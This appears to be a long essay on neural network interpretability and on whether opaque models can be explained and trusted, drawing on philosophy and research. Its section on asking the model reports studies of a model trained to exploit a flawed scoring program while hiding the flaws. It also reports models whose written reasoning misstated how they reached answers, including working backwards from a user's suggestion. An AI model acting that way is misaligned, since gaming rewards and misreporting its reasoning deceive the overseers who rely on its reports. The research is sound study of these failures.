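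In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire reinterpreted the tangled neurons he had helped make famous. The standard example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The neuron no longer sounds like an arbitrary mixture when it is described as detecting a V shape. Cammarata also found that neurons in language models come to detect additional, related text during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

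In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. For a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, though the 1.7% and 70% figures at least concern the same model. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is far too small to explain that gap, so the disagreement is mainly about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability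 research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this argument by testing whether descriptions of neurons make correct predictions. AI agents experimented on neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Most activations also mattered little. Switching off the weakest 92.2% in the groups of "expert" neurons that the model selects for each piece of text raised its prediction error by 2.9%.

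In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models of different sizes to measure how many neurons each needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At five seconds per label, reading the largest model's labels for one token would take a person more than two weeks without a break. Søgaard's point about size therefore holds even if every neuron turns out to have a clear meaning. Many of these neurons probably do routine work that an explanation could leave out, but someone has to establish which ones.

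Labels also leave out how neurons combine. In the exclusive-or network, h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 comes on when both are. If the output weight on h2 were −1 instead of −2, both labels would still be correct, but the network would compute "or". Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with one for socks, which nobody would guess from either label. What labels leave out is one reason why estimates of how much researchers understand can differ so widely. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models is understood. The linguist Chris Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

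Researchers can now label far more of a network's parts than they could in 2023. But labelling a neuron does not explain an answer, so this progress does not show whether they can explain the model's answers to more than a quarter of prompts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, who has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

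Other researchers have looked for shorter descriptions that leave out most of the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, a method for putting into words the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It uses one linear formula per layer, based on how small changes inside the model affect what comes later. In preliminary tests, their improved version more reliably picked out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The resulting words are easy to read, but they do not show how the model got from one to the next.

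Two leading teams no longer make complete explanation their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey attributes the change at Anthropic to pressing needs and new research directions, rather than to a finding that complete explanation is impossible.

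### Two accounts of the same network

More than one account can fit the same weights, even in the exclusive-or network. For inputs of 0 and 1, we can say that h1 counts the inputs and h2 corrects the count when it reaches two. We can also say that h1 adds two logical signals, "at least one input is on" and "both are on", and that the output subtracts "both are on" twice. Both accounts give the right value for each unit in all four cases, and both imply that disabling h2 makes the output equal to h1. But h1 is a number in the first account and a mixture of two signals in the second, which is what superposition is supposed to be.

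Testing the input (½, ½) helps a little in choosing between the two accounts. The counting account correctly predicts that h1 will be 1, while the logical account doesn't cover inputs that are half on. But someone who studied only the original four cases would have no reason to prefer either account.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has a single ideal explanation, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match the network's intermediate values as well as its outputs. Both of these accounts are perfectly faithful by this measure on the four original inputs.

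Large models raise the same difficulty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024–2025 different teams were mapping the features of the same model and getting different results. The finding by Arora and colleagues means that sparsity cannot settle the choice between neurons and learned features either. Sometimes, though, explanations that seem to compete are both partly right. The diagram showed the model both reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin and using a memorised answer.

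Two networks can also learn the same task in different ways, as one would expect from Ashby's point that behaviour does not determine mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition. One simple type of network used half of all possible frequencies, which would be 56 dials for the modulus 113, whereas one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper argues that all these circuits carry out a single abstract algorithm. If so, networks with different circuits share the same description at a more abstract level.

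### Features in untrained networks

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to transformers whose weights were still random, and found features there too. They often could not tell from the usual summary scores whether a set of features reflected anything a network had learned. Some features of trained models clearly came from training, but a good score was not enough to identify them.

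For example, a unit's random weights might happen to be large for the words "goal" and "referee" and small for most others. These words tend to occur in the same articles, so the unit would be most active on football reports. The label "football" would then predict its activity quite well because the random weights preserve a pattern in the texts, even though the network has learned nothing about football.

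A convincing explanation therefore has to predict what a part does for the model as well as when it is active. Removing the five frequencies from the addition network ruined its performance, a result that an untrained network could not produce because it cannot add to begin with. Replacing Texas with California inside the model changed its answer to the right city. The 73% repair that Tigges and colleagues achieved is better evidence than their 95% accuracy at recognising which passages activate a neuron, because the repair tests what the neuron does for the model.

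### Asking the model

Language models can describe their own reasoning in plain English, but these descriptions can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the diagram again showed the rough estimate and the separate last digit. A model learns to explain sums from texts in which people explain theirs, which is a different process from learning to add.

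In another test, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though it is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. The diagram showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem required the square root of 64 instead of the cosine, the model correctly computed 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

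A model can also leave out a motive. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to score well with a flawed scoring program, while penalising it for mentioning the flaws. One flaw was that the program gave higher scores to poems followed by a verse about the poem. A feature connected with these flaws was active in all of 100 short dialogues, but in only one when the dialogue format was removed. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Other habits depended less on these features. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, which the program also rewarded, most of the influence came through other paths.

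Researchers set up these cases deliberately, so they do not show how often written reasoning misleads in ordinary use. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) develops an automatic way to look for the problem by tracing circuits for selected parts of the written reasoning. The need for such methods may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

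The explanation that the model carried the 1 is short, clear and in familiar words, but it is wrong about how the model got the answer. Only evidence from inside the network revealed the error. People who blame opacity on bad descriptions therefore need a way to tell accurate descriptions from ones that merely sound good.

### Results that would change the argument

The multiplication network is the best support so far for the view that opacity comes from description. It would count against this view if people with good tools spent years studying a small network that did well on new examples and still found no short description of it. That evidence could never be fully conclusive, because someone might still find a better transform.

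Søgaard can cite the 286,000 neurons per token in reply. If researchers could describe a large model in a few pages, and an expert could use that description to predict most of the model's answers to new questions, that would count strongly against his view that size makes networks opaque. Labels for individual neurons, even accurate ones, fall far short of such a description.

Someone who regards opacity as a relation between a network and whoever studies it can accept all of these results. The addition network, for example, is now clear, but only to readers who know trigonometry. The view is hard to refute, because a counterexample would need some relevant fact about a network that no possible investigator could learn. The more practical hope that better tools will make networks clear to *people* is easier to test. It would fail if AI agents produced accurate explanations of large models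 that were always too long for anyone to follow.

The cat-and-car neuron is an unexpected example of what Latour calls blackboxing, though what was blackboxed was a claim about networks rather than a network. Researchers had come to treat tangled neurons as an established fact and built tools on that basis, until one of the people who had established it reopened the question. Latour's paradox that technology becomes more opaque as it succeeds is less well supported. Lindsey and colleagues examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it was in use as a commercial product, much as Tom West had examined the VAX while it was selling in large numbers.

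## What counts as explaining a learned model

The five dials explain how the addition network gets 37 from 100 and 50, but not why training produced dials instead of some other method. People who disagree about whether a network is opaque often have different questions in mind, or agree on the question but not on how good the answer has to be.

### Three questions about one refusal

The toy loan network refused an applicant who earned 20,000 and lived in a listed postcode, because it estimated her risk at 0.794, above the bank's limit of 0.6. We could explain this output by saying that her income added 0.8 to the score and her postcode added 1.2, which brought it to 1.35, and that any score above about 0.41 means a refusal.

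We could also ask how training produced the network, including why it gave the postcode a weight of 1.2. The answer would involve earlier borrowers, the initial weights and the order in which the algorithm processed the data. Or we could ask why the pattern the network found holds in the world. Perhaps a factory closed in those postcodes, or perhaps the bank charged people there more interest, which made it harder for them to repay. The network could have the same weights in either case.

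The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished four kinds of explanation, which Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo bring into the debate about AI in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024). A deductive explanation shows that something follows necessarily from its premises, as 0.794 follows from the weights and the applicant's data. A genetic explanation, the kind needed to answer the question about training, traces the events that led from an earlier state to a later one. A probabilistic explanation starts from statistics, such as how often people miss payments after losing a job. A functional explanation gives a part's role in a larger system.

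A good answer to one of the three questions can leave the others unanswered. For example, even a complete record of training would contain no reference to the factory.

### Too complicated or false

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, ask what people mean when they call a model interpretable. They discuss Erasmus and colleagues' view that we can already explain the outputs of deep networks. On one version of this view, any network is a chain of causes, so a printout of every multiplication between input and output explains the output, even if nobody can understand the printout. Interpretation then makes that explanation easier to understand by relating it to another one.

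Beisbart and Räz reply that researchers who try to make networks explainable want to understand the model and its behaviour, and do not seem to already have an explanation that they only need help reading. This fits ordinary usage, since few people would say that a list of every molecule's movements explained why a kettle boils. Beisbart and Räz therefore treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and define both through understanding. They suggest that the relevant kind may be what philosophers call objectual understanding, a grasp of a whole subject that covers several types of question.

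Many networks are so complicated that people can understand them only by simplifying them, and any simplification is partly false. Explanations of such networks therefore seem to be either too complicated to use or partly false.

### One classifier at two lengths

Søgaard treats the dilemma as a matter of degree. He borrows an idea from research on automatic text summaries, where summaries that condense the original more freely tend to contain more unsupported sentences. An account of a network likewise has to trade brevity against faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network does.

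The loan network is simple enough to show the trade-off in numbers. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 200 live in the listed postcodes. The network refuses all 200. Among the other 800, it refuses those who earn less than about 16,800, and suppose there are 80 of them. Here are two summaries of what it does:

- The bank refuses applicants from the listed postcodes.
- The bank refuses applicants from the listed postcodes, and anyone else who earns less than about 16,800.

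The short summary gets 920 of the 1,000 decisions right, and the long one gets them all right. Søgaard would choose the summary that minimizes disagreement plus λ times length. If each condition counts as one unit of length, the short summary scores 0.08 + λ and the long one 2λ, so the short one has the lower score whenever λ is above 0.08. The reader has to choose λ, because nothing in the network determines it.

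The 92% figure also doesn't show that the short summary is wrong for all 80 poorer applicants outside the listed postcodes. An explanation can therefore have high average faithfulness even though it is wrong for everyone who has a reason to ask for it.

This example is unusually easy because two conditions are enough for perfect agreement. With a large network, each further condition may improve the account only slightly. Saliency maps are at the other extreme. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, giving a single number for each part of the input, and Søgaard cites research that found existing versions unreliable.

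Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but note that a zip file is shorter than the original document without being easier to understand.

Søgaard sees a similar trade-off in explaining training, on a much larger scale. Researchers could try to predict the finished weights from a few characteristics of the data, such as its size and class balance, instead of following every update. For the digit-reading network, 20 characteristics would reduce the six billion interactions per batch to about 1.6 million relations for the whole of training, which is still far too many to read. Predicting only the network's accuracy would shorten the account further, but it would explain very little about how the network came to be as it is.

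### Explanations that are false in places

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* that a partly false explanation can still give people real understanding. He defends post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a trained model's output. His main example is LIME. To explain one decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model shows which features mattered near that input. Researchers used this method to find that the wolf classifier relied on snow.

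Critics call such explanations rationalisations. The linear model works differently from the network and sometimes produces different outputs, so the critics think it gives people a false sense of understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts about LIME but denies that they rule out understanding, because many good scientific models have the same faults.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It assumes that the molecules do not attract one another and take up almost no space. The van der Waals equation corrects for these assumptions and is more accurate, but students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not, and biologists explain how this habit could evolve by modeling it as a repeated game in which sharing benefits the sharer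 later. This model departs even further from reality than the gas law, since it assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

Fleisher argues that these falsehoods help because they make a model simple enough to follow, mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and remove real influences that would obscure the pattern of interest. LIME does all of this too. When it greys out the background of a cat photograph, it represents the background's influence as zero, although the actual influence may be slightly greater. On Fleisher's account, someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and she can use that information.

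Suppose LIME samples only incomes below 30,000. The linear score 0.8·(3 − x) + 1.2·p − 0.65 then matches the network's score exactly in every case sampled. At an income of 32,000, this formula gives the loan applicant a risk of 0.596, just low enough for a loan. But at her address the network's score never falls below 0.634, whatever her income, so if she relied on the explanation and found a better-paid job, the bank would refuse her again.

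Fleisher could reply that LIME concentrates on small changes, and that a 60% rise in income is not small. This is fair, since nobody rejects the ideal gas law for failing at extreme pressures. But physicists know roughly where that law fails, while the applicant gets a formula without being told where it fails. It would help to use a simplified model while staying aware of how it goes wrong, a suggestion Beisbart and Räz report from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig. They also propose that explanations have to be true but understanding may rest on models that are not, which would resolve their dilemma.

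Anyone who can query the loan network can test an explanation of it by entering 32,000 and seeing the result, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of bats. Such tests matter because, as Fleisher acknowledges, LIME and a rival method, SHAP, can disagree about which features were most important to the same decision. Attackers can also make some of these methods give misleading explanations.

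### The light on the stairs

Fleisher's argument is about understanding a network, but scientists often want to use a network to understand something else, such as a disease or the climate. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not provide this understanding on its own. Testing reliability means comparing the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not be enough.

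A staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs illustrates the problem. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. An exclusive-or network can predict the light perfectly by counting the switches that are up and cancelling the count when it reaches two. This account of how the network works is also perfectly faithful.

Inside the wall, two wires run between the switches, and current flows when both switches touch the same wire. No part of the circuit counts switches. An electrician could discover this by opening the wall. If she cut one of the wires, the light would come on in only one of the two settings that used to work. Studying the network for longer would not reveal the wiring or the effect of cutting it.

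Oh and Jin apply their argument to circuit tracing as well as to methods like LIME. A diagram of a network's circuits contains more information than a list of important features, but the extra information is about the network. They accept that explanations can suggest how a phenomenon *might* work. But scientists still need theory or evidence from outside the model to decide which suggestions deserve attention, because some of the features a network uses may be accidents of its training data.

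This does not refute Fleisher. Oh and Jin adopt Fleisher's description of an explanation as a model of a model, but they ask why a pattern holds in the world, while Fleisher mostly asks why the network gave an output. Researchers can accept both arguments if they use LIME to find out what a network relies on, but they have to answer Oh and Jin's argument if they publish the result as a discovery about the disease.

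### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan thinks scientists can learn about the world from a network they do not understand, if they have good evidence that the model is connected to the phenomenon they are studying. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and considers it a much greater obstacle than the model's complexity.

She starts with a model that nobody finds opaque. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though a coin stayed in place as long as 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The model showed how mild preferences *could* segregate a city, but not that they had done so anywhere. Limited evidence from real cities came only many years later. That evidence made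 the model more useful for understanding segregation, although nobody had learned anything new about how the model worked.

Sullivan then compares two deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. The network can help them understand why they should investigate a particular mole, though mainly in white patients, because the training photographs showed mostly white skin.

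The other network predicts people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that other evidence counts against the theory. So despite its accuracy, the network does not help us understand the origins of sexual orientation.

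The comparison shows convincingly that accuracy is not enough, but it is a less convincing argument that opacity hardly matters. The main objection is that scientists can understand a phenomenon only through an intelligible model, a requirement that Beisbart and Räz trace to the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. A network may identify a tumour as cancerous without improving anyone's understanding of tumours.

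Researchers may also need to look inside a network, or at least probe it carefully, to establish the link. Doctors know that a mole's appearance matters, but this doesn't show that a particular network responds to the right part of that appearance. If doctors had placed a ruler beside most of the dangerous moles they photographed, a network could do well by detecting rulers. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes how researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford combined generative AI with human expertise to audit melanoma classifiers, looking for which medically relevant factors influenced the predictions and where the models went wrong.

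Sullivan accepts part of the objection. She says that we could learn little from a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs, and she relies on saliency maps to rule out cases like the ruler. She claims that a rough idea of what the network responds to is enough, and that the remaining details do not matter. How rough it can be probably varies from case to case. Fleisher doubts that even full knowledge of what each part of a network tracks would remove all opacity, because the features would probably be so complicated that they would look arbitrary to us.

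Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, raises a more basic doubt about whether a network represents the world. Scientists normally decide what the parts of a model stand for, as Schelling did when he let coins stand for households. On many accounts of scientific representation, a model represents something only if people have made these decisions. Kieval argues that scientists do not make them when they apply a general-purpose network with few theoretical constraints. If so, a stronger link between the network and the world would require some of the interpretation that Sullivan hoped to avoid.

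### Studying networks as nature

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to explain the network itself, and they set a stricter standard than Fleisher does. They think researchers should study networks the way natural scientists study the weather, by observing, proposing explanations and trying to refute them. They call this a "strange" science because its objects are artificial and mathematical. Physicists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, while network researchers already have all the mathematics and do experiments to interpret it. Unlike meteorologists, network researchers can also repeat any experiment exactly.

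In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to meet four requirements:

- It is *model-level*: it concerns the network, as opposed to a larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot with a search engine.
- It is *ontic*: the things it mentions really exist in the network and are more than convenient fictions.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it follows the causes from input to output without a gap.
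- It is *falsifiable*: some result could show that it is wrong.

The account of the addition network as a set of dials does well on all four criteria. The waves appear in the weights, and the account is falsifiable because it would have been wrong if deleting the five frequencies had left the network's performance intact. A linear model from LIME is also falsifiable, but it does not describe the steps by which a deep network reached its output.

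The long summary of the loan network also falls short, although it gets every decision right. It treats postcode and income as separate grounds for refusal, whereas the network adds them into one score. This difference would matter if the bank raised its limit from 0.6 to 0.7. An applicant in a listed postcode who earned 30,000 would have a risk of 0.634 and now get the loan. Someone could predict this from knowing how the network adds up the score, but not from the summary alone. The summary matches the network's outputs but not its intermediate values, so it is not fully faithful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure.

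Their standard has drawbacks. An explanation of the network alone may leave out much of what a chatbot does if it searches the web or works with other programs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it and which concepts they already have. A safety guarantee might need a far more precise explanation than a crude attempt to steer the model would. Søgaard's λ therefore remains relevant even for researchers who insist on real mechanisms.

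The project also depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form holds that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of systems like these. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people could not grasp even with good explanations and a lot of effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the conjecture and invite others to prove or refute it. The networks that add and multiply are only weak evidence for it, since describing them required no new concepts.

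### Two networks, five verdicts

These standards give different verdicts on the same network:

| Whose standard | What it requires | The addition network | The melanoma classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | A true causal account of the output, however long | Explained | Explained |
| Søgaard | A short account that is faithful enough | Opaque until researchers found the dials | Opaque |
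| Fleisher | A simplified model that people can use | Understood | Partly understood, wherever a simplified model works |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | A tested account of the mechanism | Largely explained | Unexplained |
| Sullivan | Good evidence linking the model to the world | No obstacle to understanding addition | Opaque, but still a help in understanding skin lesions |

The standards also affect where opacity seems to lie. Søgaard's standard makes it look like a property of the network, because whether a short and faithful account exists depends heavily on the weights. Fleisher calls a model interpretable *for* a particular person if that person can understand it well enough, which makes opacity a relation between the model and the person. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an unexplained network resembles an unexplained disease, and its opacity may last only until someone discovers the mechanism.

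Some of these disagreements are mostly about words. Søgaard and Erasmus could agree on every fact about a printout of a billion multiplications and still disagree about whether to call it an explanation. Fleisher's view is also closer to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's than it looks, because the account of the addition network is itself a simplification that some hidden units do not closely fit. Both sides allow an explanation to leave things out, but only Fleisher allows it to replace the network's mechanism with a different one.

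Other disagreements depend on facts that nobody has yet established, such as whether the melanoma classifier has a short and faithful description. Beisbart and Räz point out that people may care about different aspects of interpretability, but whether an explanation addresses a given aspect is an objective matter. A marketing manager and a regulator can agree that the short summary of the loan network gets 920 of 1,000 decisions right. That may satisfy the manager, but the regulator still has to ask about the other 80.

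## Whether an opaque model can be trusted

Doctors, bankers and scientists act on the outputs of models that nobody fully understands, usually because the models have done well in tests. How much this opacity matters to them depends largely on whether a good record is reason enough to believe the next output.

### Reliability without understanding

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that an opaque model can be trusted, under a view he calls *computational reliabilism*. Someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. They don't have to see the steps that led to the output. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For instance, people can know that a bus is coming because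 they see it, even if they don't know how the retina works. Durán and Nico Formanek first applied this idea to computer simulations, in *Grounds for trust* (2019).

By reliability Durán means a tendency, since a bad model can have a run of luck. Researchers cannot observe a tendency directly, so they have to look for signs of it, which he sorts into three groups:

- **Technical performance:** low error rates, checks against real data, and methods that have worked before.
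- **Scientific practice:** whether the algorithm makes use of relevant theories, concepts and expertise.
- **Social assessment:** debate, replication and testing by other people.

High overall accuracy is not always enough reason to trust a particular output. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and a network gives the right answer for 95% of the patients who have it and 95% of those who do not. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 95 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 95 of the 590 people it flags, or 16%, have the disease. A doctor who believes every positive result because of the network's overall accuracy will be wrong about most of them, so she needs to know how often that kind of result is correct.

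Durán's own cautionary example is the network that Wu and Zhang trained to tell criminals from other people by their faces. He cites its score of 0.954 and takes this to mean that it was right about 95% of the time. In fact the score, known as the AUC, is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen photo of a criminal above a randomly chosen photo of someone else. (A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

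They also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This was a sensible check that the network had not simply memorised its examples. But random labels also break any link between the label and the type of photograph, so the check could not rule out Bergstrom and West's suspicion that the network had learned to recognise police photographs.

Durán concludes that the network's outputs justify nothing, however accurate they are, because the network has no connection to what is known about crime. Crime depends on laws and social conditions as well as on individuals. His point is close to Sullivan's about link uncertainty. He also thinks that transparency would not have helped, since it would be circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. But he allows in a footnote that a post-hoc explanation might have shown that the network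 used nothing relevant to criminality. This concession is important because looking inside a network is one way to find out whether it is reliable, so a reliabilist has no reason to give up looking.

A model's track record is also specific to a place and time. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) therefore applies reliabilism to degrees of confidence in a system, which can change as people use it.

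### Finding a result and justifying it

Scientists can often avoid relying on a network's record. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. He argues that opacity matters mainly in the context of justification.

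One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and the algebraic properties of knots but had no precise idea of what it was. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably something to find. They measured which inputs affected the predictions most, which left three geometric quantities, and used these to guess a formula. After finding counterexamples, they corrected it to

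|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³

where σ is the signature, c is a constant and the other terms are geometric. Then they proved it. The proof does not mention the network, and it would be just as good if the idea had come to someone in a dream.

Duede's other example is about aftershocks. The best theory of where they occur had an AUC of 0.583, while a neural network reached 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three had been among the network's inputs. The network gave the geophysicists a reason to revise their theory, but the revised theory needs independent evidence. This matters because Mignan and Broccardo showed in 2019 that a model with two parameters could also score 0.85.

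Duede accepts that opacity is a serious problem when someone treats a network's output as a finding in its own right, or bases a medical decision on it. A good score on held-out test data supports the output, but in his view it usually falls short of a scientific discipline's standards.

### Asteroids and black holes

Astronomers have found ways to use networks for justification too. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for the trails that asteroids leave in pictures from the Hubble space telescope. First, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails, which became the training data for a network. The network then found 2,487 more in the archive, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder see no reason to worry about the network's opacity here, because experts could check its results. The results support their view, but much depended on the check, since almost a third of the network's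 finds did not pass it.

Imaging black holes is harder because nobody can look at one and check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to work like a single dish almost as wide as the Earth. The measurements have so many gaps that very different images would fit them. The astronomers therefore fill the gaps with several algorithms and trust only what the results have in common. For example, they trust the bright ring around the black hole, but not the positions of the brightest spots on it, which depend on the method.

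These methods are slow. The famous picture of the black hole M87\*, published in 2019, used data from 2017, and planned extensions would increase observing time from about a week a year to three months or more. Neural networks could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting them or any other opaque method:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
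2. Scientists keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They first test the method where they already know the answers by other means.
4. The results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for repeated observations of the same black hole at the same resolution, but astronomers also need the fourth when they go beyond what they have seen before.

A case from cosmology shows why training data matter. A model learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. But when researchers trained it on galaxies from one set of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another, so there is little reason to trust it in the real universe.

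The fourth condition requires the methods to be independent. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of producing a certain false feature, all three will produce it only once in a thousand times. But if they all learned it from the same faulty simulation, their agreement doesn't show that the feature is real.

Astronomers used PRIMO, a machine learning method, to make a picture of the black hole M87\* about twice as sharp. They trained it on 30,720 simulated snapshots, from which it learned what fine detail usually accompanies the coarser structure the telescope can measure. Doboszewski and Elder do not consider the extra detail reliable, because no other method can confirm it. PRIMO also relies on an estimate of the black hole's mass that comes partly from the same 2017 data, so its agreement with the earlier picture is weaker evidence than it seems.

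PRIMO does not use a deep neural network, and researchers do not usually regard its technique as opaque. Doboszewski and Elder worry instead about opacity in the simulations. No simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy satisfies all eleven observational constraints, and physicists cannot tell whether the fault lies in the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods. A perfectly transparent network trained on those simulations would have the same problem.

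### Who is there to trust?

No member of a large scientific collaboration can check everything the others do, so scientists have to trust one another. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses "trust" in a demanding sense, in which trust can be betrayed. If a bridge collapses, its engineers may have betrayed us but the bridge has not, so in this sense we trust the engineers and only rely on the bridge.

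An astronomer who does not understand her detector can trust a colleague who does and who takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that if a network is essentially opaque, there is no such colleague, because the developers do not understand it either. Nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for how it works, including for choices that involve values, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours. She thinks Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists justify using opaque systems, but that their account covers only reliance, not trust.

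She gives an example of how such reliance can go wrong. Brown and colleagues (2018) designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print out and place in a scene. Image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it. Even the patch's designers did not fully understand why.

Koskinen may be asking too much of the expert. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that insisting on full transparency before trusting AI in science would be unusually demanding, since conclusions from limited evidence can always be wrong, with or without AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked. The people those doctors trusted knew what aspirin did for patients but didn't know how it did it.

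Ortmann makes a similar point about networks in *Of opaque oracles*, using the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody fully understands how it does this. According to Ortmann, scientists can still rely on it if tests have convincingly established that it is reliable for the task at hand and trustworthy researchers carried out those tests properly. AlphaFold2 faced a strict test in 2020, when the organisers of a competition asked entrants to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published.

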